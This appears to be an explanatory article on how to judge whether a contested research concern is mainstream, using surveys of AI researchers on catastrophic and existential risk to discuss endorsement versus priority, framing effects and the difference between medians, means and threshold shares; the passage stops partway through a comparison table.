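# How to measure whether a contested research concern is mainstream

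## What it means for a research concern to be mainstream

People call a research concern mainstream when the research community broadly accepts it, and fringe when only a small group does. A research concern here is a warning that researchers raise about their own subject or what it may lead to. Climate scientists warned about greenhouse gases and physicians about cigarettes. Some AI researchers now warn about catastrophic risk, the possibility that AI causes harm on the scale of a global disaster. Existential risk is the subset that includes human extinction or permanent disempowerment. Few outsiders can judge the technical arguments, so whether a concern is called mainstream influences legislators, courts and journalists. Both sides of a dispute therefore argue over the label, using surveys, paper counts, citations, conference programmes and signed letters as evidence.

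Two large surveys of AI researchers seem to contradict each other. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the question's wording, saw at least a 10% chance of advanced AI leading to an outcome as bad as human extinction. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) asked more than 4,000 researchers to write down the one thing that most worried them about AI, and 3.4% of the answers mentioned existential risk.

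The results are compatible, because the two teams measured different things. A researcher can put the chance of extinction at one in ten, expect it decades from now if at all, and still worry most about disinformation. In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, a Responsible AI UK summary for the general public, the second team answered "Our survey suggests not". That goes further than the data allow, since someone who names misuse as the greatest worry may also worry about extinction. The other survey is just as easy to over-read, because a person who types "10%" into a form may never think about extinction again. Both sets of answers are also more than two years old, from October 2023 and the summer of 2024.

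### Endorsement, priority, legitimacy and received wisdom

A concern's mainstream standing is how far a research community accepts it. This standing has three components, and a concern can rate high on one and low on another. Endorsement is the share of researchers who think the concern is real or plausible. Priority is how high researchers rank it against other concerns. Legitimacy is whether researchers can publish work on it, win funding for it and build a normal career on it.

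Respondents to a single survey can endorse a concern without giving it much priority. Grace and colleagues described the alignment problem as the danger that an advanced AI system delivers exactly what people ask for and not what they want. Some 54% of respondents called it very important or among the most important problems in the field, yet respondents did not generally think it more valuable to work on today than other problems in AI. Priority also can't be inferred from judgements of severity. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, overreliance on AI and unsafe use of it ranked eighth of 24 risks when the experts picked their top three concerns for the next five years, but twentieth for severity. That gap may partly reflect who answered each question, because the experts rated severity only for risks within their own expertise, while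 everyone picked top concerns from the full list.

A research concern can be legitimate without being widely endorsed. Physicists publish work on several contradictory interpretations of quantum mechanics, and their careers don't depend on most colleagues agreeing with them. Researchers can also endorse a concern that lacks legitimacy. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022), a survey of people who work on natural language processing (NLP, the branch of AI that deals with human language), describes a junior researcher who thinks a topic is important but avoids it, expecting that the community does not value it and that reviewers will reject the papers. If many people reason this way, there will be fewer papers on the topic than researchers' private opinions would suggest.

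That junior researcher goes by received wisdom, which is what members of a field take to be its default view, whether or not most of them hold it. Received wisdom can be badly wrong about what members believe. Respondents to the NLP survey guessed on average that 47% of their colleagues believed scaling up existing methods could solve practically any important problem in the field, but the actual figure was 17%. Miller argues in *When is consensus knowledge based?* that scientific consensus is a matter of joint acceptance, in which researchers let a claim stand as the group's position and reason from it, but need not each believe it. This helps explain how a field can keep working from a position that many members do not hold. Among the eighteenth-century scientists who used the idea of caloric, the supposed fluid of heat, some took it to be real and others treated it as a useful device.

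### The strength of the claim and the edge of the community

The measured share of researchers who endorse a concern depends on how strong a claim counts as endorsement. Grace and colleagues asked researchers to assume that machines will one day be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and to divide 100% among possible long-run outcomes for humanity. Of those who answered, 58% gave at least 5% to extremely bad outcomes such as human extinction, 38% gave at least 10%, and about one in ten gave at least 25%. These figures all come from the same answers, so whether the concern looks like a majority view or a marginal one depends on which cut-off is quoted.

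Ordinary words in survey questions also have implicit cut-offs, and each respondent sets their own. Michael and colleagues asked whether it is "plausible" that decisions by AI systems could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. Of those who took a side, 36% agreed, and some respondents commented that they would have agreed to a less extreme comparison. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), 77% of participants agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are overstated. The two figures total 120%, so at least about a fifth of participants agreed with both statements. These answers are consistent, since a person can think a risk deserves attention and also think that other people exaggerate it.

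| What respondents accepted or chose | Who they were | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | Safety researchers, academics and engineers (*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*) | 77% |
| At least a 5% chance of extremely bad outcomes | Authors at six leading AI venues (Grace and colleagues) | 58% |
| At least a 10% chance of extremely bad outcomes | The same authors | 38% |
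| A catastrophe as bad as nuclear war is "plausible" this century | Active NLP authors (Michael and colleagues) | 36% |
| At least a 25% chance of extremely bad outcomes | Authors at six leading AI venues (Grace and colleagues) | About 10% |
| Existential risk is my greatest worry about AI | Authors of AI papers on arXiv (O’Donovan and colleagues) | 3.4% |

The groups surveyed, shown in the middle column, vary as much as the wording does. O'Donovan and colleagues used the broadest group, anyone who had posted a paper in one of four AI categories on arXiv, a site where researchers share papers before peer review. That includes scientists from other fields who apply AI tools and social scientists who study AI. Grace and colleagues surveyed only people who had published at top AI venues. Even within one study, results can depend heavily on which group is counted. *Why do Experts Disagree on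 Existential Risk and P(doom)?* measured agreement on a five-point scale with the statement that technical researchers should be concerned. Safety researchers averaged 4.71, while academics and engineers both averaged between 3.7 and 4. On whether people overstate the risks, safety researchers averaged 1.57 and the other groups averaged more than 3.2, on the opposite side of the midpoint.

People tend to go into AI safety because the danger already worries them, so if a survey asks only those who have studied the question, high agreement partly reflects who joined the field. A reader of the *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk*, which defines its population about as narrowly as possible, commented that the group selects for high concern. A wider boundary avoids this problem but includes many people whose daily work, on image compression for example, tells them little about extinction. No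 boundary is neutral, but an investigator can check whether changing it changes the answer. Grace and colleagues compared authors from two of their six venues with the whole sample and found very similar opinions, so the choice among top venues seems not to matter much, though the choice between those venues and the safety community clearly does.

### Whether a measure captures standing

Construct validity is the degree to which a measure captures what its users say it measures. Two tests help assess it. Different measures of the same thing should agree, which psychologists call convergent validity, and measures of different things should be able to differ, which they call discriminant validity. A bathroom scale that gave heavier readings to taller people of equal weight would fail the second test.

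Sociologists of science have made a string of failed attempts to measure how much agreement a discipline has, as Evans, Gomez and McFarland (2016) recount in *Measuring Paradigmaticness of Disciplines Using Text*. In 1970, de Solla Price proposed an index of how quickly citations go out of date, as a sign of how fast a field makes discoveries, and it seemed to separate the hard sciences from the soft ones. Later work traced the result to the growth of the literature. In a fast-growing field most papers are recent, so most citations go to recent papers, whether or not the researchers agree. A raw count of papers about AI risk can mislead in the same way, because it will rise when AI publishing as a whole grows, even if the concern is no more widely shared.

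Other measures, such as dissertation length, the share of journal pages filled by graphs, and the concentration of vocabulary in abstracts, did better, and all of them broadly separate the natural sciences from the social sciences. Agreement among such different measures is some reason to think they reflect a common property, though researchers judged them partly by how well they reproduced the expected ranking of fields. However, while Cole found consensus in 1983 on the core knowledge in undergraduate textbooks, he found few differences between hard and soft disciplines at the research frontier. Contested concerns are usually at the frontier, so a field's reputation for agreement is weak evidence of how much its researchers agree about them.

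The surveys of AI researchers do better on these tests than their apparent contradiction suggests. Grace and colleagues asked four differently worded questions about extremely bad outcomes, and the share of respondents who gave such outcomes at least a 10% chance stayed between 38% and 51%. This is weak convergence, since the questions shared a questionnaire and a pool of respondents. The much lower figure from O'Donovan and colleagues would count as a failure only if both teams had set out to measure endorsement. If one figure measures endorsement and the other priority, they need not match.

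Surveys also have weak points. The sampling frame, the list of people or papers a study draws from, determines in practice who counts as part of the community. O'Donovan and colleagues used arXiv because no ready-made list of AI researchers existed. The response rate is the share of invited people who answered, and it depends on what counts as an answer. A low rate biases the results when the people who reply differ in opinion from those who do not. A framing effect is a change in answers caused by a survey's wording or format rather than by what it asks. In Grace and colleagues' survey, the combined forecast gave even odds that machines could do all *tasks* better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but did not give even odds for all *occupations* until 2116. The researchers could not say for certain what caused the gap of about 70 years.

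### When agreement is evidence of truth

A research community can agree on something false. For about thirty years from the mid-1950s, medical scientists held that excess stomach acid caused peptic ulcers. In 1984 Barry Marshall infected himself with the bacteria that cause them, then cured himself with antibiotics. Miller argues that the old view lasted because of several unconnected pressures. A prominent scientist had published a paper that seemed to refute the bacterial theory. Physiologists thought the stomach was too acidic for bacteria to live in. And drug companies had little interest in an illness that a single course of antibiotics could cure. These pressures all favored the old view, though none had much to do with whether the bacterial theory was true.

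Miller asks when knowledge is the best explanation of a consensus, so that an outsider may infer the claim from the agreement. He gives three conditions, each a matter of degree. Researchers must share evidential standards and basic concepts, so that they are agreeing about the same thing. The view must rest on varied lines of evidence that all seem to point to it. And the people who share the view must be socially diverse. In a thought experiment that illustrates the need for diversity, epidemiological studies and chemical analyses all indicate that passive smoking does not raise the chance of lung cancer, but an outsider then learns that tobacco companies supported every study. The evidence still looks varied, but the companies' support is now a better explanation of the consensus than knowledge is. In *The Social Epistemology of Consensus and Dissent*, Miller reports an objection from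 Stegenga, who thinks that rigorous methods for assessing evidence can serve the same purpose and that diversity is helpful but not strictly necessary.

Other philosophers emphasize freedom to dissent. Tucker requires that nobody has coerced the agreement, which rules out Soviet biologists' support for Lysenko's theory of adaptation, since opponents risked the Gulag. Longino sets more conditions: public venues for criticism, a community that responds to it, shared public standards, and a hearing for anyone with relevant expertise. Goldman replies that, on a generous reading, a group of creationists with their own peer-reviewed journals might meet these conditions. The same objection applies to any small research community that mostly reviews its own work, and it brings back the problem of where to draw the boundary.

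Vickers (2022), in *What is future-proof science?*, proposes a way to judge a claim without examining the evidence. He argues that a claim will last as long as science does if the relevant community is large, international and diverse and at least 95% of it would call the claim a scientific fact. According to Vickers, no claim that met this standard has ever been overturned. That is hard to check. In the ulcer case, he must hold that fewer than 95% of a sufficiently diverse community would have called the acid theory a fact, but a historian can only estimate the number. Miller would not accept Vickers's method because he wants to examine the evidence as well as the people. For present-day claims, collecting the numbers is feasible. *Development of a novel methodology for ascertaining scientific opinion* describes a network of 30 philosophers and social scientists who, in June 2023, invited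 20,085 scientists to rate one statement on a five-point scale.

The survey results on AI catastrophe fall short of both standards. Miller requires shared concepts, but Michael and colleagues and O'Donovan and colleagues both asked about artificial general intelligence and deliberately left the term undefined, because researchers dispute what it means. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher who took part in the survey by Grace and colleagues and later regretted it, complained in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that the questions raised extinction without specifying a mechanism. Two people who both answer "10%" may therefore have different events in mind. No survey of AI researchers at large comes near the 95% agreement that Vickers requires, either that AI will cause a catastrophe or that it will not. His standard is sufficient but not necessary for trusting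 a claim, so missing it counts against neither claim.

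## Surveys that ask researchers how likely catastrophe is

The best-known estimates by AI researchers of the chance of catastrophe come from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, ran it in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. For the first two waves, the group wrote to authors from two machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML. For the third, it wrote to authors from six leading venues, and the number of respondents rose from 738 to 2,778. Grace and colleagues have since published this third wave, the survey described above, in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research*.

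AI Impacts does not seem to have published its 2024 results. In June 2026 its *FAQ* on the survey's methods still described them as "coming soon". The latest published answers therefore date from October 2023, and it is hard to guess how opinion has moved since. Even researchers who now expect faster progress may not think the danger is greater. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, respondents' combined forecast for machines that can do every task moved 13 years earlier, yet their estimates of extinction risk hardly changed.

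### The questions and the 2023 answers

Almost every respondent in 2023 answered two questions that mentioned extinction. One was the question described above about long-run outcomes for humanity. Respondents had to assume that high-level machine intelligence (AI able to outdo human workers at every task) will exist, and the five options ranged from "extremely good (e.g. rapid growth in human flourishing)" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

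The other question came in three versions, and each respondent saw one of them, chosen at random. All three began "What probability do you put on" and ended, apart from one added time limit, with "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". About half of the respondents read that the cause was "future AI advances". A quarter read "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" instead. The remaining quarter saw the first version with "within the next 100 years" added. Because chance decided who saw which version, the groups should have held the same opinions on average, and a large difference between their answers must come from the wording. Grace and colleagues report these results:

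| What respondents judged | Answers in 2023 | Median | Mean | Median and mean in 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely bad long-run impact, assuming high-level machine intelligence | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 5% and 14% |
| Extinction or disempowerment from future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 5% and 15.7% |
| Extinction or disempowerment from inability to control AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 10% and 20.5% |
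| Extinction or disempowerment from future AI advances within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | Not asked |

On the long-run impact question, 38% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance, as did between 41% and 51% on the other three questions. Grace and colleagues write "greater than 10%" in one passage and "10% or higher" in another. The second must be correct because the median answer to the question about control was exactly 10%, so at most half of that group can have answered above 10%. The distinction matters because many people favor round numbers and answer exactly 10%.

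Respondents disagreed widely. The middle half of the answers to the first extinction question spanned 19 percentage points. Senior researchers did not differ much from the rest. In AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), the share who gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance was 58% overall, 56% among people with more than 10,000 citations, and 48% among those with 20 or more years in their field. About 68% of respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of these optimists still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance.

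### Median, mean and share above a threshold

Scientific American reported that headlines in January 2024 carried versions of the claim that researchers see a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity. That figure is a median. The same survey would also have supported a headline of 16%, or one saying that up to half of researchers see at least a 10% chance.

For example, suppose ten researchers answer 0, 0, 1, 2, 5, 5, 10, 20, 40 and 80%. The median, the midpoint of the ordered answers, is 5%. The mean, their sum divided by ten, is 16.3%. Four of the ten gave at least 10%. These figures are close to the real ones for the first extinction question. A journalist could truthfully write that the typical researcher puts the risk at 5%, that researchers put it at 16% on average, or that four in ten see at least a 10% chance. Someone who wanted to play down the concern could write, also truthfully, that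 most researchers put the risk at 5% or less.

The three figures are also sensitive to different changes of opinion. If the researcher who answered 80% lowers that answer to 20%, the mean drops to 10.3% and the other two figures don't change. If instead the two who answered 5% raise their answers to 10%, the median doubles and the share giving at least 10% rises from 40% to 60%, while the mean rises only to 17.3%.

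In the AI Impacts surveys, the mean probability that researchers gave to extremely bad outcomes fell from 14% in 2022 to 9% in 2023, and the share who gave them at least a 10% chance fell from 48% to 38%, but the median stayed at 5%. Someone who looked only at the mean would conclude that researchers had become much less worried, even though the median hadn't changed. Answers to the two extinction questions asked in both years also barely moved, which favors the view that concern changed little.

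For measuring a concern's standing, the share above a threshold is the most useful of the three, because endorsement is also a share of people. Somebody has to pick the threshold, so it is best to report the share for two or three. The mean is better suited to pooling researchers' guesses into one forecast, but a few people can dominate it. In the invented example, the two highest answers make up almost three quarters of the total. In the 2023 survey, the means for the five long-run impacts add up to 100% but the medians add up to only 75%, so the medians together don't describe a view that any researcher could hold.

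### How wording and format change the answers

Losing control of AI is one of the ways AI advances could cause extinction, so it cannot be more likely than all of them together. Yet respondents who read the narrower question gave higher answers, with a median of 10% against 5% and a mean of 19.4% against 16.2%. Given the spread of the answers, chance alone would produce a gap that large between the means less than 1% of the time. Psychologists call this pattern the conjunction fallacy, in which a specific story seems more likely than the general event that includes it. The phrase about control probably gave people a scenario to imagine.

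The table has a second inconsistency. Extinction or permanent disempowerment would surely count as an extremely bad outcome, so respondents should have given extremely bad outcomes at least as high a probability, especially since that question told them to assume the technology would exist. Instead, the mean was 9% for extremely bad outcomes and 14% to 19% for extinction or disempowerment. The most likely reason is that respondents had to divide 100% among five outcomes in the first case, but only had to fill in a single blank in the second. Grace and colleagues call the answers to the two types of question close, which is true of the medians but not the means.

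Format made a bigger difference when the team asked about dates. Half of the respondents got what AI Impacts calls fixed-years questions, such as how likely high-level machine intelligence is within 10, 20 and 40 years. The other half got fixed-probabilities questions, which asked how many years it will take for the chance to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. A consistent forecaster would give the same curve of probability over time in either format, but researchers do not. In 2023 the fixed-probabilities group reached a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence in 17 years, and the fixed-years group in 34. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the paper on the first wave, reports effects of the choice of format in every prediction question. The team averaged the two formats in that wave and the later ones, since nobody knows which is more accurate.

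The gap between the forecasts for all tasks (2047, from 1,714 answers) and for all occupations (2116, from 774) is larger still. An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so the two dates should be close. All three published waves show a gap of more than sixty years. However, this may not be purely an effect of wording, because the two sets of questions differed in other ways:

- Only the people asked about tasks read an instruction to assume that science continues without major disruption.
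- Those asked about occupations had first estimated dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and named a job they expected to be among the last to go. Thinking through hard cases may have pushed their dates back.
- Some people may have pictured employers actually replacing workers, although the question told them to consider only what would be feasible.

Changes over time are more trustworthy than any single date or percentage, provided the wording stays the same. Even the later of the two 2023 dates for high-level machine intelligence was 34 years away, compared with 37 years in the 2022 survey's combined forecast, so researchers had come to expect it sooner. But people often alter the questions they borrow. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a poll at Harvard University that adapted the first extinction question.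 The audience's mean answer was 50.5%, three times that of the AI researchers. The audience was self-selected, the poll came more than two years later, and the organizers had replaced the blank with ranges to choose from and added a qualifying phrase, so nobody can tell how much each of these contributed to the difference.

### The effect of example odds

The largest known framing effect in this area comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute held in 2022. Its 169 participants included experts on particular risks and superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. The median expert put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster at 0.38%.

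Ezra Karger and his colleagues at the institute also surveyed several hundred college graduates online. Their median answer was 2%, between those of the two expert groups. The team then showed the same people a list of about ten events and their odds, including a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked them to answer in the form "1-in-X". This time the median was 1 in 30 million, 600,000 times smaller than the first.

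The team changed both the examples and the form of the answer, so the result does not show which mattered more. Form alone has some effect, since people generally find a risk smaller when they read it as "5%" than as "1 in 20", according to *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023). A person who wants to express a given level of worry might therefore write a higher number in percent than in odds, but it is very unlikely to be 600,000 times higher.

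The examples probably had a larger effect. In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger describes a follow-up in which the team removed the least likely events from the list and found that several people had simply been choosing the lowest number on offer. He was unsure whether they were bad at judging small probabilities or just wanted to say that the risk is very low. People do attach very different numbers to the same attitude. Karger recalled that Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, told a journalist she was an optimist about AI and then put the chance of extinction at about 15%.

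Either figure could be the distorted one. During the interview, Karger asked Rodriguez for the odds that an American dies of a bee or wasp sting, and she guessed less than one in a million. After hearing the figure for lightning, she changed her answer to one in 70,000. The true figure is around one in 50,000. The example odds made her estimate more accurate, but estimates for AI can't be checked against a known answer.

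AI Impacts has replied to the suggestion that researchers who write 5% really mean something tiny. Someone whose honest guess is 0.0001% and who feels obliged to enter a whole number would enter 0 or 1, not 5. Many respondents also gave 10%, 50% or more, and it is hard to read those answers as clumsy versions of a minute probability. The effect has turned up only once, and even if it is common, the answers that people give after seeing examples may be no more reliable. Finally, if a little context made estimates collapse, researchers who have thought more about the subject should give lower numbers. They give slightly higher ones, with a median of 9% for extinction or disempowerment against 5% among those who have thought little about it. (Grace and colleagues also report that 71% of those who had thought more gave extremely bad outcomes over 10%. That cannot be right if the group's median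 on the same question was 5%, as they report elsewhere.)

The point about high answers is the strongest, because rounding cannot turn one in a million into 50%. The argument about whole numbers is weaker, because it assumes that each respondent has a number in mind and only has trouble writing it down. Karger's graduates do not seem to have had one, since they wrote 2% on one form and one in 30 million on the next. The comparison with people who have thought more about the risk is also doubtful because, as Grace and colleagues point out, worry may have led them to think about it.

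### Objections to asking at all

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the 2023 questions and declined to take part. He told Scientific American that most respondents to such surveys do not carry out a careful risk analysis, and that nobody asks them to back up their predictions. He is surely right. By AI Impacts' estimate, the median respondent spent 16 minutes on the entire questionnaire. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* also found that many AI experts have had little exposure to basic AI safety concepts.

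AI Impacts accepts that the forecasts are unreliable but defends collecting them. Even rough guesses are enough to refute the common claim that nobody who works in AI worries about existential risk, which would be a good reason for the public to relax if it were true. Governments also have to act on some guess about the future, whether or not they state it, and the guesses of thousands of informed people may be better than those of whoever is in charge.

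Dietterich would rather see money go to careful study of each risk. Such study is worth doing, but it may not produce a number that researchers agree on. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that tournament participants argued for four months, with incentives to share their best arguments, and neither side moved the other much. In a later project, 22 people who were either very worried or very skeptical each spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the question. The worried group started at about 25% and the skeptics at 0.1%, and they hardly converged. Track records have not settled the disagreement so far either. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compares forecasts on 38 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025, and finds that the experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate.

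Dietterich also objected that some questions told respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence will be built, which not every researcher expects. Of the four risk questions, only the one about long-run impact did this. If the assumption had inflated the answers, that question should have had the highest numbers, but it had the lowest. The objection is still a good reason to describe the 38% as conditional on that assumption.

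Critics have a better case against the phrase "extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". It covers both human extinction and a world where people survive but machines make all the important decisions, and a respondent may think the second fairly likely and the first nearly impossible. AI Impacts chose the wording to cover every scenario that would effectively end humanity's prospects, whether or not everyone dies, but it lists the ambiguity as a limitation of the survey. Some respondents mentioned outcomes other than extinction in write-in comments, and AI Impacts thinks extinction may account for only a small part of the reported probability. Headlines about AI wiping out humanity therefore overstate the survey's results.

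Other critics distrust AI Impacts itself, which has taken money from Open Philanthropy and Effective Altruism Funds. Both have ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources and increasingly treats AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communications researcher who studies the movement's influence, told Scientific American that some people in AI resent the attention to existential risk because they think it comes at the expense of other problems. Dietterich said many of the questions came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective".

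Katja Grace, who leads the survey, answered that opinions within AI Impacts vary more than people think, and that she has written up the case against expecting AI to cause human extinction. The group adds that it has little reason to please anyone because funding for this work is easy to find. It says much of the money is used to pay respondents $50 each, so that people who aren't worried about AI take part too. Half of the respondents rated everyday harms such as misinformation and inequality before they saw any mention of extinction.

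Outsiders can check the results without having to trust AI Impacts, because the team registered its analysis plan in advance and put the anonymized answers online. *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* announced Tom Adamczewski's reanalysis of those answers with open-source code. Openness cannot correct for the choice of subject, however. A group worried about biased hiring software would have asked the same researchers different questions and made different headlines. This matters little for measuring endorsement, because someone has to ask about a concern to learn how many people share it. But the survey's focus on extinction doesn't show how high researchers would rank that concern unprompted.

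### When a poor forecast is a sound record of opinion

A survey can show whether AI researchers endorse the concern about catastrophe even if they are poor forecasters, as long as their numbers reflect something they think. A poll of physicians in 1970 would have been badly wrong about what causes ulcers, but it could still have accurately recorded what physicians believed. By this standard, the 2023 survey provides good support for the modest claim that, in October 2023, a majority of respondents put the chance of an extremely bad outcome from AI at 5% or higher. This held for all four questions, and the two extinction questions from 2022 had the same medians that year.

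Survey answers are less reliable when respondents have no opinion until they see the question and then form one from whatever the questionnaire supplies. Some of the AI researchers surveyed were probably in that position. Those who said they had thought little or very little about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave a median of 5% for extinction or disempowerment, the same as the median for all respondents. AI Impacts cites this, with good reason, as evidence that committed worriers did not produce the result. But it also means that the overall figure rests partly on answers from people who had, at most, talked about the subject a few times. An answer of 5% from one of them may mean only that they can't rule out such an outcome. That is still an opinion, and it counts against the claim that researchers dismiss the risk, but it shouldn't be treated as a measured probability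 and used to calculate expected deaths.

AI Impacts could test how much the result depends on the way people are asked to answer. It already assigns question wordings at random, so it could show half of its respondents a list of example odds and let them answer as "1 in X". If about 40% of that group still put the chance at 10% or higher, the result would reflect a view researchers hold regardless of how they are asked. If the share fell to a few percent, most of the apparent endorsement would have come from the percentage scale. Karger said in September 2024 that his team had not yet tried this method on experts or superforecasters.

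## Surveys that ask researchers what worries them and what they agree with

Thomas Dietterich had another objection to the AI Impacts survey. He told Scientific American that asking researchers for a probability of extinction itself promotes the idea that AI threatens humanity's existence. O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London complain that such questions don't let respondents frame the danger differently. Their survey, which ran from June 20 to July 22, 2024, asked "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and let people answer in their own words.

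### From 3,718 answers to 51 codes

The team received 3,718 written answers. They first tried software that groups texts by topic, but it didn't help, so they sorted the answers by hand. One researcher read a tenth of them and drew up 65 categories. After discussion, the team settled on 51, including one for answers that didn't address the question and one for answers that fitted nowhere else. They then sorted the full set, placing each answer in up to three categories. Ananya Karanam, who did most of the sorting, acknowledges in the Responsible AI UK summary that subjective judgment shaped the categories. The paper reports no test of whether a second person, working independently, would have sorted the answers the same way.

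The most common concern was malicious use, which appeared in 10.6% of answers, followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the impact on jobs (7.1%). Existential risk appeared in 3.4%, or about 126 answers, and the share was similar in universities and industry.

Existential risk's 3.4% share is slightly above average for this survey and ranks sixteenth among the 50 codes in the published table. The shares add up to about 137% because some answers carried more than one code, so the average is 2.7%. Bias (4.5%), privacy (4.0%) and inequality (3.8%) have slightly larger shares than existential risk, while environmental harm has a much smaller one (1.3%). A 4.0% share does not make privacy a fringe concern in AI research. With this many codes, nearly every concern gets a small share, so it is more useful to compare a concern's share with those of the other codes.

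### What happens when the codes are merged

The team also coded several worries separately that are close to existential risk:

| Code | Share of answers | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment and control | 4.0% | Whether AI follows human values and stays under human control |
| Existential risk | 3.4% | Catastrophic or irreversible harm from advanced AI |
| Advanced AI | 2.0% | The development of superintelligent or sentient systems |
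| Safety | 1.6% | Unspecified fears that AI is unsafe |
| Disempowerment | 1.0% | Loss of human agency or meaning through automation |

A merged category would hold between 4.0% of answers, if these codes overlapped as much as possible, and 12.0%, if no answer carried two of them. At 12.0%, it would overtake malicious use as the largest category. The real figure is probably nearer the top of that range, because four other codes (malicious use, misuse, overuse and uncritical use) overlapped little. Their separate shares add up to 26.8%, and O'Donovan and colleagues report that nearly 25% of answers carried at least one of them, so overlap removed only about two points. The same proportion of overlap would put the merged category at around 11%, though existential risk and alignment may well overlap more, since someone who writes about AI escaping control often has extinction in mind too.

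An analyst who merges the codes for one group of related worries has to merge the codes for the other groups too. The four codes about how people use AI then make up nearly a quarter of all answers, more than twice the share of the codes about dangerous or uncontrolled AI.

There is a good case for counting disempowerment with existential risk, because the AI Impacts questions put the two together, and adding it raises the share to at most 4.4%. The case for including the advanced AI code is weaker. The paper's sample answer for it reads, in full, "I think the most interesting one is AGI" (artificial general intelligence), which hardly expresses fear. A fear that terrorists will use AI to engineer a virus would presumably be coded as malicious use instead, so 12% isn't a strict upper limit on worry about every kind of catastrophe. But however the codes are grouped, at most 12% of these researchers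 can have put uncontrolled AI first, because at least 88% of answers carried none of the five codes.

The team concludes more broadly that researchers tend to see AI as "normal technology" and not as potential superintelligence. But 51% of respondents to the same survey agreed that AGI is inevitable and 24% disagreed, which casts doubt on this conclusion. Only about 5% of those who agreed worried most about existential risk or alignment, compared with 1% of those who disagreed. Evidently a researcher can expect AGI to arrive and still worry most about something else, so the list of worries is weak evidence of what researchers expect AI to become.

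### How 3% and 38% can both be true

In the survey by Grace and colleagues, between 38% and 51% of researchers gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. Suppose that 100 invented researchers answer both surveys. Each writes down a probability for such an outcome, and each names a greatest worry:

| Number of researchers | Probability of an extinction-level outcome | Greatest worry |
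|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10% or more | Extinction |
| 37 | 10% or more | Something else |
| 1 | Less than 10% | Extinction |
| 59 | Less than 10% | Something else |

A survey about probabilities would find that 40% of this group see at least a 10% chance of catastrophe, while a survey about worries would find that 4% worry most about extinction. Both findings would be accurate and consistent with each other, but you couldn't work out either percentage from the other. The lone researcher in the third row, for example, might put the chance of extinction at 2% and still worry about it most because so much is at stake.

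An invented group can only show that the two results are compatible. The London survey gives better evidence that the form of the question could produce so large a gap. Besides the open question, it had a list of possible negative impacts on which respondents could tick as many as they liked. According to Tech Brew (2025), 77% ticked misinformation and fake news, but when the same people were asked in the same month to name one worry unprompted, only 8.8% of answers mentioned misinformation. That is about a ninth of the share who ticked it, while 3.4% is about an eleventh of 38%. Part of the gap between 38% and 3.4% may come from the different groups of researchers surveyed, but a change of format alone can evidently produce one nearly as large.

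The newest survey, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked one panel both kinds of question in late 2025. On average, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if governments and companies take no further precautions. But when each expert chose three top concerns from the list, the most common choice, weapons and cyberattacks, was picked by only 26.8% of them. The panel had given that risk an average 21% chance of causing a catastrophe.

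Each respondent had three choices among 24 risks, so these percentages can average no more than 12.5%, and 26.8% is a high score. The probabilities look alarming partly because the study set a low threshold for catastrophe. It counted any event that caused more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses, and a single severe hurricane can cost that much. The probabilities therefore can't be compared with estimates of the chance of extinction.

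### Rating, ticking and choosing

Other surveys ask respondents to rate each worry separately. Grace and colleagues asked 1,345 researchers how much concern each of eleven scenarios deserves over the next thirty years. More than 30% thought even the lowest-rated scenario deserved "substantial" or "extreme" concern, and 73% thought the same of AI helping dangerous groups make powerful tools such as engineered viruses. Grace and colleagues point out that a high rating is ambiguous, because respondents may have found a scenario especially likely or especially disastrous.

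In Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025), respondents also rated each concern separately. Between August and October 2024, Pew surveyed 1,013 people in the United States who had written papers for or spoken at AI-related conferences. About 70% were extremely or very concerned about people getting inaccurate information from AI, 55% about biased decisions and 25% about job losses.

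Nearly all these surveys cover false information in some form, which makes it a good test of how much the format matters:

| What respondents did | Share concerned about false information | Survey |
|---|---|---|
| Rated it as deserving substantial or extreme concern | 86% | Grace and colleagues |
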